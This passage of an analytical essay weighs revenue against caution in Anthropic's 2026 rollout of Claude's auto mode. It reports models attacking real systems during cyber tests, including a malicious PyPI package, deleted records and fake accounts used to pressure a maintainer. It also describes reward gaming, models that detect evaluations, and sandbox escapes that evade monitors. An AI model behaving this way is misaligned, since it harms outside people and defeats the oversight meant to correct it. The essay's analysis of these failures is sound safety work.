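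Many decisions fit both accounts, because a careful company may also expect care to pay.

### How auto mode spread

Anthropic introduced auto mode in steps during 2026, and each step widened its use.

| Date | Step | Results Anthropic had published | Who chose auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Test release on the Team plan | Its own tests, including the 17% miss rate | The user |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users | Nothing new in the notice | The user |
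| 14 August | Default for new sessions on most paid Claude Code plans | The experiment with paid testers, outside attacks, flagged sessions | Anthropic, unless the user or an administrator had set another default |
| Week after 22 October | Default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans | The August results, all from Claude Code | Anthropic |

Anthropic was fairly candid about the risks of auto mode in March. It warned that the mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and it recommended isolated environments. Two days after the test release, the blog gu-log (2026) summarised Anthropic's results, including a test in which the full check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation.

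By August, the announcement no longer included that recommendation. Anthropic now advised users to review Claude's actions themselves only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The new evidence justified relaxing the advice somewhat, but a check that outperforms inattentive people can still be too weak to use without a sandbox.

The October extension had less published evidence behind it. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but notes that the published data covers only Claude Code. Mistakes in other Claude apps can be harder to undo. A sent message can't be taken back, for example, while a programmer can usually reverse a bad edit.

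The order in which customers got auto mode as the default counts against the revenue explanation. Pro, Max and Team customers pay for subscriptions, so their longer runs bring in little or no extra money directly. Customers who pay by usage, and who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, had to wait. In August Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise and API customers within about a month, but in late October it was still telling Enterprise administrators that they would get an email before their organisations switched. But large customers can also complain most effectively about a surprise, so Anthropic may simply have been more careful with them.

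Anthropic credits an author and seven contributors in the August announcement, but doesn't say who approved the change or what test result would have stopped it. One of the contributors, Vorwerck, also wrote the promotional account of auto mode's customers. Without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic based the decision on the evidence or had already made it.

The timing also looks awkward, because Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August, eight days after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems.

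### The security-test incidents

The break-ins happened during exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. An outside company had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. Anthropic had also switched off the cyber safeguards that its released models have, as is standard in such tests.

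In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

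On 30 July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. On 9 September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that description and concluded that the models had been misaligned. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

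Anthropic first blamed an operational failure, which better isolation would have fixed. That explanation was more convenient than misalignment, which is a fault in the product. This is what one would expect if revenue came first, though Anthropic attributes its first explanation to its hurry to disclose. The correction six weeks later counts in Anthropic's favour, because nobody had forced it to reach the harsher verdict. But by then it had agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Because it expected METR to read the same records, Anthropic had a good reason not to be caught defending a weak explanation.

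A similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that sells no agents. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026).

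AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused its cyber tests. AISI has nothing to sell, but it made a comparable mistake and responded in much the same way, so the incidents are poor evidence that revenue makes testers careless.

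The two organisations disagreed about why the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. In September, Anthropic had suggested that its models' reasoning had become less biased because of changes to training. The training explanation suits a company selling the newer models, but it could still be correct.

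### Why a default isn't a verdict on the model

Someone choosing a default only has to ask whether users will come to less harm under it than under the alternatives. Changing the default therefore didn't require declaring that people could trust Claude, which would have been reckless during this investigation.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a million tasks. At the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, 864 would get past human approval and 110 would get past auto mode. If the agent turns out to attempt three times as many, the figures become 2,592 and 330. Auto mode is still the better default, even though users should trust the agent less. The comparison doesn't show whether 330 harmful actions are acceptable, and it could change if users took the new default as an endorsement and gave the agent riskier work.

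Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic also found that the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. That is a reason to keep the classifier on, but the models still attempted all three, so decisions about the models need different evidence from decisions about the classifier.

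*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. One reason for the risk was that people can productively give a more capable model more autonomy, and so check it less.

### Decisions that cost money

Anthropic's smaller precautions are weak evidence of restraint. It stopped charging most subscribers for the tokens that the automated check uses, but the check uses few tokens, and making it free removes a reason to turn it off. Advising people to review high-stakes changes costs Anthropic nothing, and it makes the customer seem at fault if an unreviewed change goes wrong.

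In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That month it also put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with extra safeguards, so the restriction delayed wider sales by roughly two months. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its own staff could use the model widely as an agent.

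Some precautions disrupted the company's own work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Much of this work protected Anthropic's own assets, including its models, so a company that cared only about future revenue might have done it too. But Anthropic gave up product development that customers would have noticed sooner than this work.

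The clearest sacrifice of revenue involved the US government. In February, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic lost business because it refused to sell a use that removes people from decisions, but deciding about weapons is quite different from deciding whether a coding agent may run a command.

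### Caution as marketing

In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) suggests that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The company courts businesses by emphasising safety. On this reading, calling a model too dangerous to release advertises that it is very capable, and describing an incident frankly gives customers reason to expect that the company will be honest with them.

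The Mythos restriction shows why this reading is hard to dismiss. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger had some basis, but the restriction also drew attention to a real commercial strength.

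Anthropic discarded the training in February, long before it could earn any praise for doing so, and described this publicly at the end of August. Losing three days of training would be an odd way to seek publicity, though its staff may have expected to publish the story eventually. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that used caution mainly to impress people would presumably have emphasised it to investors, unless it thought investors wanted to hear something else.

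If caution attracts customers, Anthropic can be both careful and profitable, so its public decisions can't show which it would choose if it had to give up the other. The choice is harder when customers can't see the caution or when rivals would benefit from it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow its frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. That may be sensible, since a rival could take its place, but it also means that competition limits what Anthropic will give up for caution.

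### OpenAI and Google

At least one of OpenAI's defaults is more conservative than Anthropic's. Codex still sends approval requests to the user unless someone chooses the automated reviewer, even though OpenAI, like Anthropic, charges businesses for tokens and argues that its reviewer works well. Google's enterprise default lets terminal commands run without a prompt but restricts which files the agent can reach. Three developers with similar incentives have settled on three different defaults, so revenue alone doesn't determine the choice.

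OpenAI has also disclosed that its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic says this disclosure prompted the search that found its own July incidents.

OpenAI gave the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and nobody defending it. AISI says this supports the rating, which describes how much a model can do, not whether it will follow instructions. OpenAI still sells GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rating is better evidence that the company will admit to a risk than that it will give up revenue because of one.

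Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of giving up revenue to keep people involved in what its agents do.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warns that as AI systems act with less human oversight, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". According to Nolan, it also discloses that Anthropic's models now get around some safety techniques more easily, for instance by hiding what they are trying to do, and that the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

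People may also be unable to keep up with the checking. Anthropic warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". By the spring, it already had a similar problem in its own training work. Staff were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using.

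The warnings are only modest evidence of caution, because US law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares, and a company that leaves one out may be sued. Anthropic's warnings went further than most. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A long list informs readers, but it also protects the company from such lawsuits.

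Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warns that agents acting for users could expose it to large legal claims, which gives it a reason to be careful. But Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. In a disaster that large, other people would bear most of the loss, so the developer would have the least incentive to prevent the most harmful incidents.

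### When a model suspects a test

Even a developer with no stake in the result would struggle to judge the latest models, because they can suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers see misbehaviour in 0.4% of cases. If it never suspects a test in real use, customers see misbehaviour in 10% of cases, 25 times as often. Running more tests would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate customers experience.

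The real distortion could be much smaller, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, based on the model's internal activity. By this measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. If the example used 43%, testers would see misbehaviour in 5.7% of cases instead of 10%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour.

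In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic recreated the scenario, Mythos 5 did serious harm in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves this way might do more harm in tests than in real work, unless it also mistook real work for a test.

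This problem affects tests by AISI, METR and customers as much as the developer's own. Independent testers have less reason to prefer the flattering interpretation, but they see the same distorted behaviour. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they're being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use. This is sensible, but the developer holds most of that data, so outsiders may come to depend even more on the developer's evidence.

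Monitoring has its own weaknesses. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring?") describes an AISI experiment in which models were asked to escape a simulated sandbox. The monitor, much like auto mode's classifier, saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded undetected, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

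A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can still miss an attack. When Anthropic tested such monitors on its own incidents, they missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

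### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party governing body, rather than the developer selling an agent, assess the agent. The body would issue the developer an autonomy certificate describing how the agent behaves, and other developers and their agents could rely on it. The researchers suggest using certificates in risk assessments, safety frameworks and the design of multi-agent systems.

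Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so the certifying body could certify a particular arrangement instead of declaring a model trustworthy. It might approve a coding agent to work alone inside a sandbox with an automated check, but require a person's approval before the same agent accesses a live database. Feng and colleagues also want tests in which a user works with the agent, because ordinary benchmarks measure only what it can do by itself. Such tests could show how much a person's involvement improves the result.

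Under this proposal, if developers choose and pay the certifier, it may become as lenient as Gujarat's auditors were. Developers also release new models every few months, and a certificate for Mythos 5 would have provided little information about Mythos 5.2. The certifier would also face the same problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

But a certifier could make some decisions without better tests. Before the October extension, it could have asked Anthropic for results from the apps that were about to change.
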